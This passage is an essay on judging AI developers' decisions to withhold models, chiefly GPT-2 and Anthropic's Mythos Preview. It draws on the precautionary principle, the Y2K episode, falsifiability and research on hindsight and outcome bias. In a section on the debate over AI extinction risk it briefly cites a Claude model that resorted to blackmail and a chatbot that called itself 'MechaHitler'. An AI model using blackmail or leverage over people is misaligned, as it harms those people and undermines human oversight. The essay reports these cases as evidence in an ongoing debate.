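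Sunstein objects that the strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks rules out everything. Releasing Mythos Preview in April would have helped attackers, and withholding it left most defenders without it, so a strict rule against creating risks would forbid both. He thinks the principle seems helpful only because people who invoke it overlook some of the dangers. He adds that self-interested groups use it strategically, as European farmers did against American competitors who grew genetically modified crops.

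In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the strong version is meant to make firms investigate the hazards of their products before anyone is hurt, and that it does not ignore trade-offs or demand the removal of all risk. On this reading, it gives developers a good reason to test models thoroughly before release, but no guidance on what to do if they are still unsure after testing.

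Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, keeps the principle but limits it to cases that meet three conditions. The decision-makers must have no probabilities they can trust, they must care little about the gains they would give up, and some possible outcomes must be unacceptable. Gardiner takes these conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who used them to say when people should follow *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

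The earlier figures show why maximin needs such limits. The worst result of releasing the model is a loss of 1,000. The worst result of withholding it is a loss of 510, which is 10 from withholding itself plus the half of the 1,000 that withholding fails to prevent. Maximin therefore favours withholding whether the chance of harm is 5% or one in a billion.

GPT-2 meets only the first of Gardiner's conditions. Spam, impersonation and misleading articles are bad, but people already lived with them, and many researchers cared a good deal about having the model. Mythos Preview comes closer, since Anthropic feared severe effects on economies and national security. But Anthropic also rated the catastrophic risks it tracks as low, and withholding the model meant giving up a large benefit, its ability to find flaws. Gardiner remarks that critics of the precautionary principle in practical cases often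 show only that its conditions are not met. Likewise, the principle may be sound, but it doesn't cover these two decisions.

Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which is meant for worst cases to which nobody can attach probabilities, might cover a warning about human extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the principle to argue for regulating AI before there is conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Even then, according to Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, scholars seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility, so someone still has to judge roughly how likely it is.

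*There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on whether any single rule can capture sensible caution, and points instead to the varied practices used in navigation. A ship's captain in unfamiliar water slows down and takes soundings without first deciding that the worst possible outcome must determine what to do. Staged release is easier to defend as a practice of this kind than as an application of maximin.

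### Two defences of real decisions

In 2019 Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. GPT-2, he wrote, "probably won't break the internet, but it could make it a much worse place." He worried most about *astroturfing*, the faking of public support for a cause. In an earlier American campaign against net neutrality rules, people had spotted many fake comments because they followed nearly the same template. A model that could write endless different comments would remove that clue. The comments would not need to be long or especially coherent, so GPT-2's tendency to become incoherent in longer passages did little to reduce the risk.

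Zelikman also thought that GPT-2 was a good case to practise on because the stakes were fairly low. Researchers and lawmakers could work out how to handle risky models before a more dangerous one arrived. The threshold leaves out this benefit. If the practice is worth B, withholding is worthwhile when p × r × L + B is greater than C, so a large enough B could justify withholding a nearly harmless model.

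Defending the decision as a rehearsal protects it from the charge that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but weakens the link between the decision and the danger. A developer that wants a rehearsal can say so, as OpenAI partly did when it called its decision an experiment. A developer that relies on alarm to get attention risks losing some of the trust it will need for the next warning.

The programmer Simon Willison defended Anthropic on the day it announced Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be warranted and gave reasons that readers could examine at the time.

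Some of the evidence came from people outside Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux operating system, had said that AI-written reports of security flaws used to be obvious rubbish but had become real about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports, many of them very good. Willison also looked up a flaw that Anthropic said the model had found in the operating system OpenBSD. He found the fix, dated 25 March, and the code around it was about 27 years old.

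Anthropic also reported that its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Willison concluded that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, even though he was not going to get the model himself.

His case fits the threshold better than Zelikman's does. The Firefox result is relevant to p because it is evidence that attackers could do more with this model than with the last one. The age of the OpenBSD flaw is relevant to L because it suggests that old and widely used software contains serious weaknesses that skilled people have missed for decades. The partners' repairs are relevant to r. This evidence doesn't provide a number, but it was available in April, and a calm summer would not make it a worse basis for a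 decision made then.

### When others can build the same model

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would do the harm cannot get something similar elsewhere. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publishing research changes less if attackers and defenders would soon have learned the same things without it, a factor they call *counterfactual possession*. If attackers would get a similar model just as soon, r is close to zero, and no value of p can justify withholding the model.

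The table shows how high p must be before withholding pays, if the cost is 10.

| Share of the loss that withholding prevents (r) | Possible loss of 100 | Possible loss of 1,000 | Possible loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | never | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | never | never | 10% |

When r is zero, even maximin stops favouring caution. The worst result of withholding is then the full loss of 1,000 plus a further loss of 10 from withholding itself, compared with 1,000 for release. A developer that calls a model terribly dangerous and says that others will soon have one may therefore be weakening its own case for withholding it.

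Both developers were in roughly that position, since each had said that others would catch up. Zelikman also expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear online within a few months, and accepted that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain from such a model were best able to build it.

This does not immediately make r zero, because some attackers are slower than others. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers of GPT-2 into people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Withholding the model could do little to stop the well-funded groups, but it might delay the others for months. In 2019 Howard most feared a foreign government, so r was small for that danger. It was larger for someone who mainly feared amateurs flooding forums with abuse.

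A delay can also have lasting effects if defenders use it well. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* relates the value of letting defenders go first to three things: whether adversaries have substitutes, how much of what is at risk the defenders cover, and whether they deploy their defences. As an invented example, suppose attackers with no comparable tool would cause half of the likely damage, and defenders with early access look after 60% of the vulnerable systems and install half of the necessary repairs in time. If withholding helps only against those attackers, r is about 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. With a possible loss of 1,000 and a cost of 10, the threshold rises from 2% to nearly 7%, so withholding is no longer justified at a 5% chance of harm.

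Those figures may be too pessimistic, because they leave out the benefit of repairs against attackers who have other tools. They still show why repairs mattered so much for Mythos Preview. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing knowledge brings less security benefit in AI research than in computer security, where defenders can often use the knowledge to make a repair. Mythos Preview is an AI model that makes discoveries in computer security, so a head start could do permanent good, but keeping other defenders out was also more harmful.

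In the worst case, r is negative because attackers build their own model while withholding keeps defenders from preparing, so the delay adds to the harm it was meant to prevent. Howard had this worry about GPT-2. A developer cannot dismiss this worry just by showing that its model is dangerous, because the more dangerous the model is, the more defenders may need it.

### Whose estimates count

An outsider can roughly estimate r from what competitors have published and how much a copy would cost. The values of p and L are harder to check because they depend partly on tests that only the developer has run and partly on guesses about what criminals and governments would do. In 2019, EFF complained that OpenAI had given outsiders a list of dangers without the analysis behind it.

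A developer's interests can also push its estimates in either direction. In the running example, society's threshold is 2%. Suppose publicity worth 8 reduces the company's net cost of withholding from 10 to 2. If the company cares about the whole of society's loss, it will withhold whenever p exceeds 0.4%, so at 1% it will hold back a model that society would be better off having. This is what Marcus suspects. If there is no publicity and the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, it will release the model unless p exceeds 20%, which is the excessive haste that Acemoglu and Lensman expect from private firms.

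To judge a developer's decision by what was known at the time, an outsider would need a record, written before the outcome was known, of the developer's estimates, the evidence for them, and how soon it expected others to catch up. The outsider could not simply accept whatever number the developer had in mind.

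## The charge that the defence of caution cannot be refuted

Critics of precautionary withholding object that no result could count against the warning. Harm would prove it right, and if no harm occurs, its supporters can say that the precaution worked, that the harm is still to come, or that everyone was lucky.

The objection goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Adler's followers could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it was overcoming feelings of inferiority, and say the same of a man who dies trying to save the child. They took this as a strength of the theory,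 but Popper thought it a weakness because nothing anyone did could have made them give the theory up.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes this charge against people who warn that AI might kill everyone. He asks them, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that the danger was getting close, and complains that they usually reply only that he can't prove it won't happen.

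Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three members of the AI company Mechanize, make this charge more precise in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that does not exist yet, but they think a theory about how training shapes AI should also make predictions about today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendliness of current chatbots as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever is going on inside them. The reviewers reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be plotting to poison everyone.

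When the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The reader has a point, because a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. Popper offered his criterion to tell science from other things, and he did not think everything outside science was false. Still, it is hard to justify great confidence in a claim that nobody can check.

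Andreessen and the Mechanize reviewers were writing about human extinction. Warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview should be easier to test, because spam and break-ins can happen within months and people can count them.

### What can be tested

The rule that caution is worthwhile when p × r × L > C does not describe the world, so no observation could refute it. The same is true of the advice to insure a house if losing it would ruin you. People can still reject the rule for other reasons, for instance because it ignores who bears the loss.

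The numbers that go into the rule do describe the world. To estimate C, the cost of withholding, someone can ask what customers and researchers went without. Damage from similar incidents gives some idea of L, the possible loss. Comparing those who took the precaution with those who didn't gives some idea of r, the share of the loss that the precaution prevented.

The chance of harm, p, is the hardest to test, because a 5% chance is compatible with both a disaster and its absence. Popper recognised that a statement of probability never strictly contradicts an observation, so scientists have to agree on when a result is too improbable to accept. A forecaster who says 5% once is therefore safe from refutation, but one who says it of forty separate releases can be refuted by such a standard if ten end in disaster when only two were expected to.

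Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. This second rescue was still fair, because it too gave observers something to look for. Lakatos objected to theories whose defenders keep adding explanations that only fit what has already happened.

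A supporter of caution can use any of the three explanations of a quiet release in either way.

### "The precaution worked"

If people prepare well for a disaster, it does little damage, which then makes the danger look small. This is the *preparedness paradox*. A related idea is the *self-defeating prophecy*, a prediction that fails because people heard it and changed what they did. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* explains that the sociologist Robert Merton included it among five sources of unintended consequences in a 1936 essay. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, more workers organised, and this slowed the process Marx had described.

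Both ideas explain how a warning can be sound even though nothing happens, but neither is evidence that any particular warning was sound. Calling a case a preparedness paradox assumes that the preparation prevented something, which is what the critic denies. People who prepare for an imaginary danger also see no disaster. Merton's idea at least allows a simple check, since a warning that nobody acted on cannot have defeated itself.

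To show that a precaution worked, its supporters need a similar case in which nobody took it. Thomas (2017) repeats an unusually clear example in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. The software that ran an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and on 31 December 1996 it shut the plant down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software. Its staff heard what had happened, overrode the system by hand and saved millions of dollars.

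### The Year 2000 problem

The larger problem that Thomas was describing, often called Y2K, arose because many old programs stored the year as two digits and so would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and aircraft might all fail at once. Thomas estimated that the world spent between $300 billion and $500 billion on preventing this, and very little happened when 2000 arrived.

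The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger before the date. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) observes that managers who recommended a full programme of repairs ran almost no risk of looking foolish, since they could credit the repairs if nothing broke. Managers who preferred to fix systems only after they failed would have taken the blame for any breakdown.

But countries prepared to very different degrees, and some who raised the alarm had predicted which countries would suffer. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that a US Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers. A British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany, among other places, for five weeks around the new year. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that 15% of Italians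 knew what the bug was. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did schools and small firms elsewhere that had done little to prepare. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted.

Supporters of the repairs suggested that such countries had fewer computers that could fail. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the bug was supposed to be worst in old machines running old code, so a computerised country with old equipment should have had more trouble than the United States.

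Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, has a better explanation. He says countries that started late used what others had learned. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few pennies. Lakatos would allow this kind of rescue, because it implies a fall in prices that anyone can look for. Quiggin objects that better software tools would not have helped much if engineers really had to check vast numbers of separate devices. He also asks why Australia did not wait and do the same. Part of the answer may be that somebody had to go first, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that going first was expensive.

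In its final report, the same Senate committee called the mild outcome abroad "somewhat surprising". The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) offers four explanations, and some are easier to test than others:

- The committee had poor information about other countries. This explains why its forecast failed but predicts nothing new.
- Those countries did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than it had realised. Such work would have left invoices and staff records.
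- Multinational companies got their host countries to prepare. If so, places with few multinationals should have had more failures.
- Backup plans worked better than expected. Operators' logs should then show staff switching to manual control and correcting faults.

Quiggin complained in 2005 that nobody had seriously evaluated the spending, so these tests seem to have gone largely unused.

His own comparison also has a weakness, because Italy did a good deal to prepare. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, explains that the widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for Italy covered only the government's coordination office and left out billions spent by departments and businesses. Thomas cites estimates that spending in 1999 was about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. So the comparison is mostly between countries that spent a lot and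 countries that spent less. Governments also said little about what went wrong. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

Engineers could look for the danger more directly by setting a computer's clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear operator did this in 1998, the computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. These faults were real, even though Italy got on well without a large campaign. But testing also eased one of the greatest fears, that chips built into lifts, vehicles and factory equipment would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 they expected 0.001% to fail.

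This evidence suggests that repairs to critical systems prevented serious failures and that much of the other spending achieved little. Quiggin favoured repairing critical systems vigorously and waiting for everything else to break. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* treats the episode as a hopeful precedent for preventing an AI disaster. That is reasonable for the reactor, but less so for checks on equipment such as office microwave ovens.

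Investigators could compare GPT-2 with similar models that other groups published without such a long delay. For Mythos Preview, they could compare software that Anthropic's partners repaired early with similar software that the partners didn't reach. If attackers with an equally capable model broke into the second kind much more often, that would be evidence that the repairs worked. If they broke into neither, that would be evidence against the claim that the precaution worked.

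### "The harm is still to come"

Anyone who says the harm may still come later should give a date. Two weeks into January 2000, Goodwin reported that experts expected only 5% of Y2K problems to appear in the first few days, and he listed dangerous dates, including the first monthly close on 31 January, the leap day and the end of the first quarter. The research firm Gartner expected problems to peak in the middle of the year, with some lasting into 2003.

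These were good forecasts in that events could prove them wrong, and the large later wave never came. By the end of February the Senate committee expected only minor nuisances, and Quiggin reports that Y2K programmes planned to last for years closed within months.

One serious harm did come to light late. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. Some women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition. The harm had begun in January, when all seemed quiet, so it is fair to ask for time before calling a release quiet, as long as the person asking says how much.

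In 2019 Jack Clark gave a time period for his forecast, but a forecaster who cannot do that can tie the forecast to an event instead. For example, they could predict a sharp rise in computer break-ins within twelve months of someone publishing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If the twelve months pass without such a rise, the forecaster can make a new prediction, but the old one still counts as a miss.

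### "We were lucky"

*Y2K aftermath* was subtitled "Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky". A single company might well have been lucky. But if 100 unprepared companies each had an independent 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance that all of them would escape is about 1 in 38,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for many escapes, unless the chance of failure was small to begin with. It is a much better explanation for one quiet release of one model, but it is also harder to test with only one case.

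Near misses can provide evidence about whether luck prevented an accident. At four in the morning on 1 January 2000, the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields had a different date from their master computer and shut down. Thomas says there was never any danger, because the weather was fine and nobody was flying. Someone who attributes the lack of accidents to luck can cite those conditions.

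A record of near misses can add a lot to the evidence from a year without a disaster. Suppose a forecaster expects people using a certain model to carry out one disastrous attack every three years on average, and to fail narrowly ten times for each success. If these events happen independently, a year without a disaster has a probability of about 72%, so it would be only weak evidence against the forecast. A year with neither a disaster nor a narrow failure has a probability of under 3%. If investigators found no narrow failures that year, and would have noticed them, the forecaster could no longer plausibly attribute the result to luck.

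If a filter blocked an attack, that is evidence that the precaution worked, but if the attack got past every defence and failed only because the server was off for maintenance, that looks like luck. Either way, the attempt counts against the view that nobody would use the model for harm. Records of these attempts are easier to keep for a hosted model like Claude Fable 5, because the developer can see the requests. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with GPT-2 once they had downloaded it.

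### The sceptic's excuses

People who dismiss a warning can protect their view from refutation in the same way. They can take an uneventful release as proof that the model was harmless, and explain away any incident as too small to matter or as something criminals would have managed without the model.

In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory" when the date passed. Sceptics said they had been right, supporters of the repairs took credit for them, and a few believers in the apocalypse suggested that society had collapsed and the authorities were hiding it. A reader who had worked on such systems added, and Quiggin agreed, that the press will attack preparation whatever happens, as a waste of money if nothing goes wrong and as a failure if something does.

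Quiggin gave an example of the problem himself in the same discussion. Another reader was glad that engineers had not followed his advice with GPS, the satellite navigation system, whose clocks rolled over in August 1999. Quiggin replied that the smooth rollover had supported the sceptics, but also that fixing systems like GPS had been important. If engineers had fixed GPS, however, both sides should have expected the rollover to go smoothly.

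Whether an incident is "too small" depends on what people expected. Goodwin listed failures in the safety systems of ten nuclear power stations and an hours-long outage of American intelligence satellites. He wrote that these would have been big news in any other week. Sceptics could fairly have disputed the satellite example, since Thomas attributes that failure to a botched Y2K repair, but they would have had a harder time disputing the hospital tests.

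Barnett and colleagues also have to explain incidents that seem to count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think reveal alien motives in AI, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. That may be true, but they do not say what an AI would have to do to count as alien. Their claim that the most plausible future dangers have direct precedents in existing systems is more open to refutation, because a serious harm of a wholly new kind would count against it.

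Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, the collection of past technology panics behind the essay on SATAN, as evidence of a pattern. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a new technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. A collection that included only failed warnings could not show how often warnings fail.

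Quiggin and his fellow sceptics passed one demanding test. During 1999 they predicted that the new year would be uneventful even in countries that had done little to prepare, and widespread failures in Italy would have publicly proved them wrong. Sceptics about a withheld model can take the same kind of risk by saying in advance how large a rise in successful attacks would change their minds, and what would persuade them that the model was responsible, such as novices carrying out break-ins that had previously needed an expert. Marcus bet that Anthropic had overstated the danger of Mythos Preview but specified neither, so his bet is as hard to score as the warning.

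## Whether the outcome may count when a decision is judged

Marcus judges Anthropic's warning by what happened afterwards. Brundage thinks OpenAI's caution should be judged by what OpenAI knew at the time, which would make the uneventful release irrelevant. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people use outcomes when judging decisions. They have found that people tend to give outcomes too much weight, but that outcomes sometimes deserve some weight.

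### Knowing how things turned out

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, describes an experiment in which Israeli students read about 150 words on a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. They then estimated from the passage how likely each of four endings had been. One group was not told the ending. Each of the four other groups read an extra sentence that gave a different ending as fact, so three of them were given a false one.

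Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The second group also gave a Gurka victory a lower chance, 14% instead of 21%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was.

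Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, it was 8.7. Anyone who tries to judge OpenAI by what it knew in February 2019 has much the same task as the students who had to guess.

People's memories of their own predictions also change after the event. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

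A feared disaster that never came is an event of the second kind. People who know that GPT-2 caused no visible disaster will probably underestimate how dangerous it could reasonably have seemed beforehand. This is a reason to distrust OpenAI's remark in 2025 that its caution had been "outsized". Hindsight would not explain Brundage's disagreement, because it would have led him to remember the danger as smaller, though he did have a reason to defend the decision, having taken part in it. Hindsight also doesn't explain the view of the academics who, according to Howard, thought in February 2019 that OpenAI had no good reason to withhold the model, because nobody knew the outcome yet.

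Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated it with 890 people and found the bias again (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their average effect as 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025). FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but it may use the same data as Seda and colleagues' study, because both looked at depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words.

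The wider evidence is stronger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. For GPT-2, that would mean reading what people wrote in February 2019 instead of asking them what they remember thinking.

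### Judging the same choice by its result

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimate of how likely an event was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether the result still affects people's judgement of a decision when they know the exact odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

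The students knew the 8% figure, which was all the physician had known, so the death gave them no new information about how well the physician had chosen. Rating a decision as better or worse because of a result that the decider could not have known is called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take the result into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

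Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has held up well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the choice, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. The study used only one scenario, so the size of the effect may differ for other decisions.

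Most of these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought that the result should count. Only 44 clearly said it should not, and even they rated the decision higher when the patient lived. So a person who condemns OpenAI's caution because nothing happened may believe that decisions should be judged this way, rather than be making a slip that they would correct if someone pointed it out.

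A developer that withholds a model is more like someone who turns down a bet and then learns it would have won than like the surgeon's patient. Baron and Hershey tested this kind of case too, asking 40 people to rate choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A fair roulette wheel would settle the gambles. In one set, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300.

| The man's choice | What the wheel showed | Average rating |
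|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

In an experiment, people thought less of the safe choice when they learned that the risky one would have turned out well. Critics judge OpenAI's caution in the same way when they take the uneventful release of the full GPT-2 in November 2019 as proof that it could safely have been published in February. They also know less than the participants did, because no one found out what would have happened after a full release in February.

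Across all the gambles, the result of a bet someone turned down mattered about half as much as the result of one they took. If the same is true of AI developers, people will blame a company whose release ends in disaster more than one whose caution looks needless. That would give a developer that cares about its reputation some reason to be too cautious.

### Lucky escapes

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both differently from the one who failed. Only chance separates a near miss from a failure, so a judge who ignored luck would have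 rated the manager with the near miss and the one who failed alike.

In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. After a lucky release, a developer could therefore keep the same estimate of the risk and still take more chances with its next model.

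How people respond to a near miss depends on what they hear about it. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) describes an experiment in which people faced a hurricane threat. Those who knew of an earlier near miss that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who had no such information or who knew of a near miss with some obvious bad news attached. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes related research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur".

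Most people would take a quiet release as a sign that the model was safe. Suppose a criminal group obtains a newly published model, plans to use it against a hospital and breaks up over money before the attack. The public and the developer both see six quiet months, and the developer may test its next model less thoroughly, although nothing about the first model made it safe. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. The near miss would therefore probably stay hidden.

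These experiments cannot show that any particular quiet release was a near miss, because the researchers decided how much luck was involved and told the participants. With GPT-2, people disagree about whether there was a disaster to escape. Without evidence of attacks that narrowly failed, someone who feels a little safer after a quiet release may simply be learning from experience.

### When the result is fair evidence

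The experiments could identify a bias only because the participants knew everything relevant that the decider knew. Outsiders who judge an AI company rarely know that much. Baron and Hershey say that a judge who does not know what probabilities the decider was working with can learn something about them from the outcome. If all anyone knows is that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to suspect at first that someone decided badly.

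They add that judging by results is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. Marcus's suspicion that Anthropic profits from alarm is therefore a good reason to track how the company's warnings turn out.

The same two psychologists returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992), with a subtitle about when such judgement is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research that had failed to show that judging by results was a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary version is to argue that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it must have rained.

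Lipshitz's point is a good objection to inferring a bad decision directly from a bad result. It has less force against the more modest inference that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. That inference holds if bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good ones do, just as a wet street is evidence of rain if streets are wet more often after rain than at other times.

OpenAI's decision in 2019 left outsiders guessing about a great deal, as EFF complained at the time. An OpenAI employee who had read all the internal tests could judge the decision from them, and would learn nothing more about its quality from an uneventful year. An outsider who had seen none of the tests could reasonably take the uneventful year as a sign that they had been less alarming, or less reliable, than OpenAI's announcement implied. The two could therefore draw different conclusions from the same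 year without either being biased.

The employee might still learn something for next time. If the tests had suggested that spammers would rush to use GPT-2 and none did, OpenAI should trust such tests less when it assesses its next model. But the lack of spammers alone would not show whether the tests were poor or whether they measured the quality of the text correctly and somebody at OpenAI misjudged what spammers wanted.

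Outsiders have little need to infer from later events whether Anthropic was honest about Mythos Preview's hacking skills, because the AI Security Institute tested those skills. They could see much less of Anthropic's reasons for expecting attackers to do severe damage, so later events are more useful for judging those reasons.

### One case and many

The other condition Baron and Hershey give is a series of similar decisions. A person who draws cards from a deck without knowing its make-up gradually learns how many are red, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing, no matter how many they draw.

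An outsider can learn about a developer in the same way. Suppose one company calls a model dangerous only when an unguarded release would have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, while another does so when the chance is 1%. An outsider would learn very little from one harmless release about which company they are dealing with, because it would happen 80% of the time with the first and 99% with the second. Ten independent releases would all be harmless about 11% of the time with the first company and 90% with the second. After ten harmless releases, the outsider would therefore have good reason to think that the company warns about small risks.

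Even that would not prove the caution excessive, since a 1% chance of a large enough loss can justify withholding a model. But it would be reasonable to stop assuming a 20% risk when that company calls a model "dangerous".

People are likely to lose trust faster than this. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. For some, the classmate first picked a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck holds few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet among the 29 students whose classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Among the 29 whose classmate switched after a black card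 and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, although that classmate had made the better decision.

Aiyer and colleagues cite a similar finding that the results of risky investments changed how much people trusted a financial agent, even though chance had determined those results. People could lose too much trust in a developer after one quiet release, or place too much in an alarmist after one disaster.

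### What each view can claim

An uneventful release doesn't by itself show that withholding the model was a bad decision. It can be a reason to put less trust in estimates that the developer kept private. But two warnings, only one of them followed by an unguarded release, are too few to justify a large drop in trust.

A decision to withhold a model should be judged by what was known at the time, even if later events seem to vindicate it. If spammers had flooded the internet with GPT-2's text in December 2019, that would not by itself have proved that OpenAI was right to wait. But outsiders can't be expected to ignore the outcome while the developer keeps its reasons private. If it publishes those reasons before anyone knows how the release turns out, outsiders too can judge the decision without hindsight.

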